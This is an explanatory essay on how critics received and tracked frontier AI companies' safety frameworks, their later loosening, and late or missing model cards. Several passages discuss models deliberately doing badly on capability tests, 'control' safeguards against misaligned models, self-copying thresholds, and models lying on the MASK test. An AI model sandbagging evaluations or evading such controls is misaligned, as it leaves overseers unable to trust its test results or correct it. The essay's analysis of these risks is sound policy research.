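In *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP* (2023), a close and fairly friendly reading, Vaniver mainly objected that a test can show that a model has an ability but can't show that it lacks one. Anthropic was relying on being able to predict a model's abilities or discover them before release. Vaniver thought abilities might appear suddenly, and wanted Anthropic to keep checking ASL-2 models after release. Vaniver, who had friends at Anthropic and a financial stake in OpenAI, praised Anthropic for planning its finances around a possible pause and for making one person responsible for the commitments.

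Another objection concerned how to treat a model before anyone had tested it. Anthropic would assume that it was ASL-2 and apply ASL-2 security. If tests then showed that it could help terrorists or copy itself onto the internet, it might be too late to secure it. Pausing could also tip off thieves that Anthropic had something worth stealing. One commenter replied that Anthropic's safety buffer dealt with this, because the tests were meant to give warning well before a model became dangerous. Vaniver answered that the policy still did not specify whether to go ahead with ASL-2 security if Anthropic's researchers thought there was a 10% chance that the next fourfold increase in effective compute would produce an ASL-3 model. The commenter considered this an engineering problem and thought that more sensitive tests could make a missed warning very unlikely.

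Vaniver found a smaller flaw in the comparison with search engines. Anthropic measured a model's danger by how much it added to what people could already find, which changes over time. If plans for a killer drone turned up on Google, a model that gave them out would no longer count as adding much, so a company with such a model would benefit from the plans being public. Vaniver suggested always comparing models with what search engines offered in 2021. Vaniver also worried that the method might work well for the step from ASL-2 to ASL-3 and so give false confidence about the next step, where models might be able to disempower humanity.

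In the discussion of *RSPs are pauses done right*, David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, disputed Hubinger's claim that researchers could reliably test what a model could do. Krueger argued that people keep finding new ways to get more out of a finished model, such as prompting it to reason step by step or connecting it to other software, so people elsewhere may find abilities that a company's testers missed. Hubinger wrote that the point gave him "some pause" and that he had probably put his claim too strongly. He still thought the problem manageable, because such tricks had so far added little compared with scaling, and a company could restrict its largest models to a few partners and test the systems those partners built.

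A model might also deliberately do badly on a test. Greenblatt thought this was a big problem but expected that researchers could mostly work around it by first checking whether a model was *capable* of interfering with its tests, which is probably easier than preventing the interference. He thought tests could then show roughly when the chance of catastrophe passed 1%, though 0.1% might be harder.

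Habryka found this plausible for a model picked at random. But a company under an RSP would spend billions of dollars to get its model past the test, and he doubted that any test could withstand that. Greenblatt agreed that tests for when a company may proceed were "very tricky", and he did not claim that his own danger tests would survive a determined effort to make a model look stupid.

They still disagreed about whether anyone could make a sound safety case for a dangerous model. Both thought researchers were far from being able to determine a powerful model's goals. Greenblatt put more hope in "control", meaning safeguards that would stop a model from doing serious damage without being caught, whatever its goals. He gave a 70% chance that, for models capable of speeding up AI research thirtyfold, control would cut the risk by a factor of three to five while making the models about half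 as useful. He said it would not work for much more capable systems. Habryka expected control to be much harder than Greenblatt did, but they ran out of time before Greenblatt could argue for his numbers.

Greenblatt later wrote that he roughly stood by what he had said but had become more cynical. He no longer expected companies to commit in advance to tests they could not cheat. He thought they might instead promise to let an outside reviewer see all the evidence and make a public statement about the risk.

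### Would weak policies keep out better law?

Hubinger replied under Campos's post within a day. He said he found the post very frustrating because it was nearly all about whether the existing RSPs were sufficient, and he already agreed that they were not. He cared about whether they would make stronger laws easier or harder to pass later. Campos had given this question one paragraph, in which he expected companies to push for a weak version and thought politicians would have trouble telling it from a strong one, since the policies contained no figures for the risk. Campos also thought dangerous models would arrive too soon for governments to correct a bad first law. But Hubinger expected AI's growing economic importance to open new opportunities for legislation in quick succession.

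Wasil put a similar argument to Karnofsky. He thought the British government wanted something substantial to show voters and might be satisfied with a mild measure from the companies. Karnofsky later replied that supporters of stronger rules should call an RSP an improvement, argue that it was insufficient, and count on winning that argument.

Campos also objected that Karnofsky's "robustly good compromise" left out everyone more worried than Karnofsky, and pointed to the strong reaction against RSPs. Karnofsky confirmed that he had meant a compromise with people who wanted less caution, because he thought that was the most likely way to make progress.

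Wasil wanted to reverse the burden of proof. He thought an RSP let a company keep scaling until someone showed that its model was dangerous, and that governments might be willing to make the company show that scaling was safe. Karnofsky asked how much proof Wasil had in mind. He thought nobody knew how to rule out that thieves might steal a model and that later techniques might then make it dangerous, so requiring companies to do this would amount to an immediate pause. If the standard were lower, he thought Wasil's proposal might be compatible with RSPs.

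### The case for stopping

Some critics would have welcomed an immediate pause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) reviewed the safety policies that companies had submitted to the UK government before its November summit. In it, Nate Soares wrote that "there is no responsible scaling" of the most advanced systems, because any technical work that brought smarter-than-human AI closer carried an unacceptable risk. He thought it was good for companies to start naming the conditions under which they would pause, but he wanted them to pause by default and scale only when they met stated conditions for really needing to.

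Soares reviewed six companies' submissions and gave them all an F, though some got "a much higher F grade than others". He ranked Anthropic first, closely followed by OpenAI, and Meta last. His colleague on the review, Matthew Gray, rated OpenAI and Anthropic about equal and persuaded him to move Google DeepMind above Microsoft, partly because DeepMind had mentioned bioweapons and Microsoft had not. *AI Safety Policies*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's review of the same submissions at Cambridge, had given Anthropic 82% and Google DeepMind 75%. Its marks were much higher because it assessed only whether the companies had done what the government requested, while Soares assessed whether the policies were any good. Gray often found little to evaluate. For example, he was not sure it mattered that one company offered up to $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another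 up to $20,000.

Soares wanted governments to cap the computing power used in training, track chips and halt the development of better chips indefinitely. He also proposed that a panel of independent actuaries estimate how dangerous each company was, so that nobody had to rely on the companies' own assessments. Campos wanted something similar in order to make company policies safer, but Soares wanted to find out whether the companies should be allowed to continue at all. Soares also asked what would happen if the tests revealed danger and the leading companies said they could not proceed safely, while small research groups were not far behind. He had not seen anyone else discuss a plan for that.

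Hubinger had complained that people who called for a pause never said what would end it. Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter for a six-month pause, replied in a comment on *RSPs are pauses done right*. He wrote that the pause should end when developers could show outsiders that continuing was safe, which they might never be able to do. He did not trust a company to decide this for itself, because the competition that made it reluctant to pause would also make it eager to resume. Greg Colbourn, who also wanted an immediate halt, found Hubinger's complaint enraging. He said companies needed only to stop building bigger AIs, and could work out later whether and how to restart. Another commenter, Adam Scholl, quoted Dario Amodei telling an interviewer that the RSP "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". Scholl took this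 as a sign that Amodei liked RSPs partly because they hindered companies so little.

Supporters usually answered that a full stop was unrealistic. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, disagreed in the discussion of *We're Not Ready*. He cited surveys suggesting that the public would support a strongly enforced global pause, and thought that moral disgust with AI researchers and their funders could shut the industry down without new laws. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, thought the companies were already too powerful for a public backlash to slow them much. Greenblatt could imagine the public supporting a limit on training, but was much more sceptical about the pause that Karnofsky had described, which would also stop the production of advanced chips. He wrote that such a pause, if it lasted more than ten years, would probably destroy companies like the chip designer Nvidia and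 cause huge job losses and a large fall in the stock market. He acknowledged that he might be overestimating how much chip production a useful pause would have to stop.

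## How did vague thresholds and revisions cost the policies support?

Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened parts of their policies well before Anthropic removed its commitment to pause in February 2026. They usually said experience had shown them a better approach. Researchers who compared the old and new texts often found that the new one required less, or left more to the company's judgement. Some of these critics had been sympathetic at first.

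### Anthropic's second version

Anthropic's first policy lasted 13 months. When the company replaced it in October 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who a year earlier had defended Anthropic against the charge of recklessness, compared the two texts in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. These were the main changes:

| Subject | September 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | After every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | "Routinely" check whether a fourfold increase or six months of improvements has passed since the last full assessment |
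| Weapons | Substantially more risk of catastrophe than from search engines and textbooks | Significant help to people with basic scientific training, compared with what they could do using the online resources of 2023 |
| Self-copying | Passing half of the sample tasks triggers ASL-3 | A "checkpoint" that leads to more testing and preparation |
| AI research | No separate ASL-3 threshold | Doing the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speeding up AI progress, triggers ASL-3 security |
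| Reckless competitors | Looser rules only in an extreme emergency, in consultation with governments | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without equivalent ones |

Anthropic gave practical reasons for changing its policy. Testing every three months had pushed its teams to run tests often instead of making them more thorough. The company had also reviewed its own compliance and found small lapses, such as finishing one set of tests three days late. It thought these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better way to track compliance.

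Some of the changes were improvements. Vaniver had complained in 2023 that a comparison with search engines would drift as more dangerous material appeared online, and Anthropic now used search engines as of 2023 for the comparison. Stein-Perlman liked that Anthropic had published its plans for ASL-3 safeguards, though they weren't binding. He thought testing every six months was fine then, but expected to be uncomfortable with it once models were closer to being dangerous and improving faster. He also objected to the word "routinely", because with it Anthropic had not quite promised a full assessment every six months.

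Stein-Perlman was more concerned about who would make the decisions. In 2023 Anthropic had listed specific safeguards for releasing an ASL-3 model. Now it mostly promised to make a case later that its safeguards were good enough. Stein-Perlman accepted this, since it is hard to work out the right safeguards in advance, but a great deal then depended on who judged the case. Under the new policy, that was almost entirely up to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a job that had just passed to the co-founder Jared Kaplan. Stein-Perlman wanted strong outside audits. Without them, he thought, the policy would fail the "LeCun test", named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who is dismissive of catastrophic risk. A policy passes if other companies would be safe simply by adopting it, whatever their leaders believed.

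The AI research threshold included a number, but it was hard to use. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and early 2024. Computing power accounted for a factor of 4.2, better algorithms for 2.8 and improvements after training for 3. The threshold was two years of such progress in one year, which is 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold. Stein-Perlman pointed out that nobody can observe effective compute directly, so researchers infer it from benchmark scores, which are noisy. And if AI speeds up the research but not the supply of chips, computing power still grows only 4.2-fold, so the other factors together have to grow nearly 300-fold instead of 8.4-fold. That requires non-hardware progress to run about 2.7 times as fast, although the threshold sounds like a doubling. A company that waited to observe a full year of 1,000-fold growth would also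 be progressing faster than that by the end of the year.

One commenter in the discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* went further than Stein-Perlman and wrote that Anthropic's red lines now depended on the personal judgement of Dario Amodei and Kaplan. Another commenter replied that the first policy had not fixed its tests in advance either, and that the two executives' role was to approve or reject a report in which staff argued that a model was safely below a threshold, so they could not simply declare a dangerous model safe. The critic apologised and withdrew both points, but still thought that Anthropic had given up on objective triggers. The critic's reason was that in 2023 a model crossed the line if it passed half of the tasks, whereas now Anthropic decided whether it had crossed, through a process that the company mostly did not describe. The critic suspected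 that Anthropic had been "crudely eyeballing the risk" all along, and was disappointed to see it write this into the policy.

The defender found a different gap. If Anthropic discovered that a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were in place, the company could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. But it had not specified what would happen if the full safeguards proved unworkable, so the interim measures could in principle last indefinitely.

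### SaferAI lowers its rating

SaferAI, which Siméon Campos runs, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 after the revision. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI objected mainly to the move from precise definitions to descriptions. He had expected the policy to become more specific as the technology advanced and Anthropic got better at managing risk. He thought Anthropic was now asking people to trust it to handle things appropriately, and that a company under competitive pressure could easily shift such loosely described goals.

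Papadatos probably judged the first policy too generously. A forum user who checked his complaint agreed that the policy had become vaguer and that the threshold had risen a lot, from early signs of self-copying to automating a researcher's job. But the old security rules were already vague, and another passage in the 2023 policy suggested that the sample tasks behind the 50% figure were only illustrations.

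By July 2025 SaferAI was scoring companies on 65 criteria, from 0% if a company's framework did not mention the subject to 100% if it covered it in an exemplary way, Semafor reported. Anthropic came first with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both fallen since SaferAI's first round in October 2024. Campos acknowledged that writing down their plans at all had been a big step for many of the companies. That December, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied the 65 criteria to twelve companies' frameworks. They had adapted the criteria from other high-risk industries and grouped them under identifying risks, analysing risks, treating risks and governing the process.

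These ratings reflect Campos's 2023 view that a company should first set a limit on risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) breaks down the marks for whether a company had defined how much risk it would tolerate. Anthropic got 25% for its verbal description and zero on the two criteria that required numbers, an average of about 8%. Every company got zero for explaining how it had arrived at its limit, which counted for a fifth of the mark, so Anthropic ended up with 7%. xAI, which had put numbers on some risks, got 57%.

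But xAI had the lowest overall score of the five, and a reviewer in 2026 called its thresholds "effectively non-binding" because nobody at the company had clear authority to act on them. Precise thresholds let outsiders catch a company breaking its rules, but they don't force the company to follow those rules. Anyone who rejects Campos's model of risk management, perhaps because nobody can yet estimate these probabilities, will also give a low score less weight than he does.

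### OpenAI and its competitors

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version set two thresholds, High and Critical, for what a model could do without safeguards, replacing the old grades for the risk that remained after safeguards. A model that reached High needed safeguards in place before release that would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and one that reached Critical needed them during development too. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and made AI self-improvement its own category.

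OpenAI also added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It promised to stay more protective than the other developer.

OpenAI's clause has a sensible rationale, since blocking help with a cyberattack in one model prevents less harm if anyone can get the same help from another company's model. But METR's escape clause would have made a company admit that its own scaling was no longer safe, whereas OpenAI would only have to announce an adjustment and could add that this made the world hardly any more dangerous.

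GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* concluded that the practice of judging a model by its marginal risk, meaning how much danger it adds to what is already available, needed closer scrutiny. Anthropic had reasoned this way in its 2024 footnote, which argued that the extra risk from its own model would be small. But small additions accumulate. Suppose four companies take turns releasing models, each 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one on the market. None of them thinks it has added much, but after four releases the danger has risen by 46%. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor would prevent this if OpenAI kept the promise and could measure the difference, but the competitor could still use the same argument.

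Stein-Perlman had trouble telling whether OpenAI was meeting even its ordinary requirements. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, he noted that OpenAI said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks but offered nothing substantive about security, including which attackers it thought it could keep out. He guessed that OpenAI's security was slightly above SL2, the second of five levels defined by the research institute RAND. Google DeepMind said it had reached SL2, as its own framework recommended. He found that entirely credible but thought SL2 was too weak to prevent misuse of the models the company already had.

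### A late change to the security rules

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended its policy again. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

Before the amendment, the ASL-3 security standard required strong protection against theft of the model's weights by most attackers, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic dropped this requirement for employees who had, or could get, access to the systems that process the weights. It called them "sophisticated insiders" and treated the change as minor. It argued that theft was not a large part of the danger from a model that might help amateurs build weapons, and that the risks from a model able to automate junior researchers did not depend on theft.

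Ryan Greenblatt, who in 2023 had hoped that Anthropic would find it hard to weaken its policy, criticised the change the day after the release. He welcomed the new safeguards but objected that Anthropic had quietly lowered the requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. Outsiders did not know how many employees had the relevant access. He thought the exclusion could be large if most of the technical staff had it, and that it would also matter for outside attackers, because criminals often get into a company by hacking an employee and using that person's access. He also thought employees would find it harder to hold Anthropic to its standard, because one of the easiest ways for them to judge the company's security is to ask whether they could steal the weights themselves.

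Greenblatt did not accept Anthropic's reasons either. He argued that thieves might steal a model for its value and let it spread, and that other people could then find better ways to get dangerous help from it. A less careful developer could also use a stolen model to speed up its own research. Stein-Perlman made a similar point about attackers hacking insiders, and presumed that Anthropic had changed the standard because it could not meet the old one.

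That is a guess about motive, and Anthropic may have had good reasons to think the old standard excessive. But supporters argued in 2023 that a company with unfinished safeguards would have to either hurry to finish them or wait. In May 2025 Anthropic instead relaxed the standard with a single amendment.

### Tests that settle nothing

A company could follow its policy and still not know whether a model had crossed a threshold. Holden Karnofsky warned in 2024 that a low score on an easy-to-run test can show that a model is safe, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it is dangerous. As models improve, they start to score high on these tests, and the company loses its evidence that they are safe.

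Low scores can also understate what a model can do. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 in 2024, its evaluation teams did not believe that the model had crossed any of the company's warning lines, but they expected that they had substantially underestimated its abilities. They had not fully trained away its refusals, and their prompts and supporting software were probably far from optimal, especially for weapons. Their results therefore did not establish that the model lacked the abilities they were testing for. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low. Stein-Perlman did not believe this, though he doubted that better methods would have shown the last round of models crossing a threshold.

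Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 passed the weapons threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. By February 2026 the uncertainty had grown. AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* noted that Anthropic had difficulty measuring thresholds, particularly in biology. The company explained that its models now passed many of its quick biology tests, so the tests no longer supported a strong argument that the risk was low, but they did not support a strong argument that it was high either. Anthropic had helped with a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more capable models were available by the time such a study finished.

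Precautions are a reasonable response to this kind of doubt when the safeguards are affordable, but they do much less to get governments to act, which the policies' supporters in 2023 ultimately wanted. A company that says "we cannot rule out that this model is dangerous" has a weaker case for restricting everybody than one that can show the danger.

For AI research, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6, released that same month, could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. The model had passed most of the automated tests that were supposed to rule this out. But a junior researcher also has to manage a vague project for weeks and understand what colleagues need, and short tests with clear answers do not measure that well. Anthropic therefore relied heavily on a survey of 16 of its staff. It reported that none believed the model could be made into a replacement for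 a junior researcher within three months, even with better tools, and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

The Anthropic employees who assessed the model may well have been right, since they used it every day and knew what the job involved. But they worked for the company that wanted to release it, and no outsider could repeat the test. Their answer mattered less than it might seem, because Anthropic already had its ASL-3 security in place and published an assessment of the model's sabotage risk anyway. Still, the 2023 policy had included a pass mark that outsiders could at least have disputed.

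### A threshold that could come too late

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is more precise, but it has a different problem. Under the April 2025 framework, a model reaches the threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist. It also does so if it can bring about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example) and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

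A critique on LessWrong in May 2026 argued that the threshold would trigger years too late. Some arithmetic supports this worry about the second condition. If AI made OpenAI's research three times as fast for two years, the company would make six years' worth of progress at the 2024 rate without ever meeting the condition. If research became five times as fast and OpenAI waited four months to be sure that the speed would last, it would make another 20 months' worth of progress in the meantime. If the threshold is meant to give people time to prepare for faster research, it fails because it is met only after research has already sped up.

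The first condition might catch the danger earlier, as OpenAI could argue it is meant to, but that depends on what the company counts as superhuman. A large number of AI systems that are merely competent researchers could also speed up the work a great deal. A model would reach the lower High threshold much sooner, since it has to be only as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Reaching that threshold requires stronger security but does not make OpenAI stop.

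### The July 2026 study

By the summer of 2026, critics could cite the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold.

The institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. It gave them public documents, news reports and other evidence up to 3 June 2026, and survey answers from five of the companies. Reviewers graded only the areas they knew about and chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. Five companies had published safety frameworks. For these, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. No company got an overall grade above C+.

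The finding about pledges rests on the reviewers' judgement rather than a count of the clauses each company changed, and the institute attributed several of the details to a single reviewer. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had replaced a unilateral pause with a promise to *consider* pausing, depending on its competitors, which "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The criticism of OpenAI concerned its April 2025 clause on competitors. The institute said Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, but the company's 2024 announcement had not mentioned a pause, so it had advertised much less of a commitment than Anthropic had.

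The reviewers also had strong views on AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the Future of Life Institute had long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members shared its concerns. One was David Krueger, who had challenged Evan Hubinger on testing in 2023. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in a statement published with the institute's index that companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the reviewers' finding that companies had made their promises conditional. But readers can check most of the changes in the published frameworks themselves, and the panel gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade despite blaming the company for the damage.

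The French company Mistral, which came last and had not published a safety framework, told Axios that the index penalised developers who let anyone download their models. It argued that customers could add the controls they needed, and that it was also risky to let a handful of companies decide in private what was safe.

### The companies' defence

The companies' main answer is that they wrote these policies before they had much evidence and so had to be able to change them, as they had said from the beginning. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans for updating the policy alongside conditions for halting development. Anthropic argued in October 2024 that AI was advancing too fast for anyone to anticipate which safety measures would suit future systems. It has acted on that view, publishing four further amendments between April and July 2026 alone.

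This is a fair defence of several changes. Anthropic had guessed at the three-month testing schedule, and had a year's experience with it before changing it to six months. Using 2023 as a fixed baseline for the weapons comparison improved the policy. The argument is less convincing for the security change of May 2025, which came days before the old rule would have applied. Papadatos did not object to revision but wanted to know why the policy had become less specific after a year of learning, and the argument does not explain that.

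Karnofsky, who by 2026 was working on the policy at Anthropic, conceded part of the critics' point. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, and had warned that it might drop key ones if other developers did not make similar promises. But he said it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

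## Which promised documents were late or missing, and what did researchers conclude?

Critics could trace the changes to Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies because both companies had published the old and new versions. To judge whether a company is following its policy, outsiders need its safety framework, which sets the limits. They also need a system card or model card, in which the company reports a particular model's test results, to tell whether that model has exceeded those limits.

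Supporters in 2023 had counted on outside criticism, which is hard to offer when a company does not publish its tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that publishing results gives the public some evidence for a company's safety claims and lets other researchers look for faults in its methods.

According to the text reprinted in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, the companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 promised to "provide public transparency" about how they carried them out, except where this would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information.

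### The Seoul deadline

The signatories had until the Paris summit, on 10 February 2025, to publish their frameworks. Three days before the deadline, MLex (2025) reported that four more companies had joined the original sixteen. In March, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published policies. The table combines that count with METR's later list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

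| Status | Original signatories | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft only) | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something related | IBM, Samsung | |
| Still had no framework on METR's later list | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

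IBM summarised its existing AI governance without saying how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

Some of the twelve published frameworks also left out the Seoul promise to hold back a model that was too risky. METR found conditions for halting deployment in only eight of the frameworks, and conditions for halting development in seven. Cohere, Nvidia and xAI included neither. Cohere wrote mainly about risks to its business customers, such as malware and insecure code. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which leaves Meta a lot of room to decide that protection is too expensive.

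The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the original sixteen companies nine days after the deadline. It concluded that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment, including Meta, which had published a framework. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) breaks the results down into six companies that complied, four that partly complied and six that fell short. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The Midas Project found vague thresholds at every company, though it gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic credit for addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

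### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, and announced that the model beat competitors by "meaningful margins" on industry benchmarks. According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), a spokesperson said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". Google had still not published the card a week later.

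Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It was six pages long, and one AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome", according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The card accompanied a "preview" version of the model, which the campaign group PauseAI considered essentially the same as the "experimental" version that the public had been using since March. PauseAI's timeline, *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, notes that the first card did not mention any outside testing. On 28 April Google added that "third party external testers" had taken part, but did not name them. PauseAI wants a halt to AI development and is not neutral, but its dates fit Fortune's reporting.

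That August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by PauseAI, accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked Google to set a timetable for publishing safety reports on future models. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models underwent rigorous checks "including by UK AISI", the government's AI Security Institute. But Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing the model.

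Google has a reasonable defence on the timing. In Seoul the companies promised to assess risks before deployment and to report publicly on what their models could do, but they set no date for the report. Requiring a card on release day might also lead staff to rush the tests, so a fixed deadline of a month after release could work better, but Google had not announced one. The signatories had also promised to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved in their testing, and Google did not do so for months, even when reporters asked.

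### OpenAI and xAI

In early 2025 OpenAI also released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, weeks before publishing its system card, according to Fortune. The delay mattered because OpenAI had found that models like Deep Research, without safeguards, were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

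xAI's draft framework of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, wrote Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for The Midas Project. The company described procedures that "could be used", and did not publish a fuller version until August, six months after the deadline. In the meantime, in July, it released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, without a model card. It published one in August.

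The August framework had an unusually clear rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things they believe to be false. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the rule did not apply because the model was for programming. Gallagher replied that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with models that act by themselves, as coding models do. The later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just under the limit.

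### Reports that do not support their conclusions

A company can publish its test results on time without showing that its model is safe. Zach Stein-Perlman made this complaint about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025).

One of Stein-Perlman's examples was OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI said its models were close to its high-risk threshold for biological weapons but had not reached it. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On the first, o3 did so well that OpenAI thought the test was nearly too easy to be informative. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially beat human experts. These results seemed to him to suggest that o3 was dangerous, and certainly did not rule that out. OpenAI might have had good reasons for its conclusion, but it did not explain them or say what result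 would have changed its mind.

He also thought the companies were underestimating their models by testing them badly. Meta had reported low scores on some hacking tests, but when other researchers repeated the tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. The model was not dangerous, but Meta's argument for that was wrong.

The number of attempts also makes a large difference. A model with a 10% chance of passing a task on each attempt has about a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. Anthropic allowed ten attempts in its first policy, reasoning that developers could probably improve a model that succeeded 10% of the time. By 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were giving models only one attempt at AI research tasks. Google DeepMind had also allowed one attempt on its only test of this kind and reported a score of about 0.15, but later recalculated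 the score with several attempts and got about 0.72.

One reader defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that a high score on short tests may greatly overstate a model's practical use because those tests do not require it to remember things over a long project or learn as it goes. That is a fair reason for high thresholds, but a company can explain it in its report. Stein-Perlman thought companies could easily explain how they interpreted their results, but that better testing and firm accountability would take more effort.

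He was unsure how much any of this mattered, because he did not expect test results to affect companies' decisions much. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards after testing Claude Opus 4, which is some evidence against his view.

OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. It rated the model High for cybersecurity, which under its framework appeared to require safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI said at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that these might not appear to meet the standard. It argued that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher,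 concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Gallagher noted that no independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

### Who kept score

Several small groups tried to track this. Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, a website that scored seven companies on their safety work. He weighted each criterion by its importance and by how much it could reveal about a company. The scores did not always match the companies' reputations. In July 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) scored the companies on their planning for a scenario in which dangerous abilities arrive soon and safety proves hard. Google DeepMind got 26%, Anthropic 14%, Microsoft 1% and the other four zero.

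Stein-Perlman did not put much trust in his own numbers, and wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. In September 2025 he announced that he was no longer maintaining the site. He had been one of the few people who regularly compared the companies' documents, and by then companies were publishing more and longer ones.

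The Midas Project continued its work through Watchtower, a website that records policy changes and apparent violations. One case concerned Google's Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance", but it did not publish any. A spokesperson told The Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, Gallagher suspected that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. This is only an inference, since longer reasoning alone can raise scores. But Google's promise depended on performance, so it applied even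 if the underlying model had not changed.

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored what companies had promised in twelve frameworks. The scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have improved a great deal by copying each other. Stelling and colleagues thought low scores might be natural in such a young field, but they found many commitments too vague for outsiders to determine whether a company had kept them. They concluded that the frameworks might be better understood as tools for companies' internal work than as a way to hold companies accountable.

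The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also covers areas such as testing, whistleblower protection and openness. The overall scores below range from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The last column shows the latest grades for sharing information.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | B- |
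| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 1.12 | 0.88 | D |
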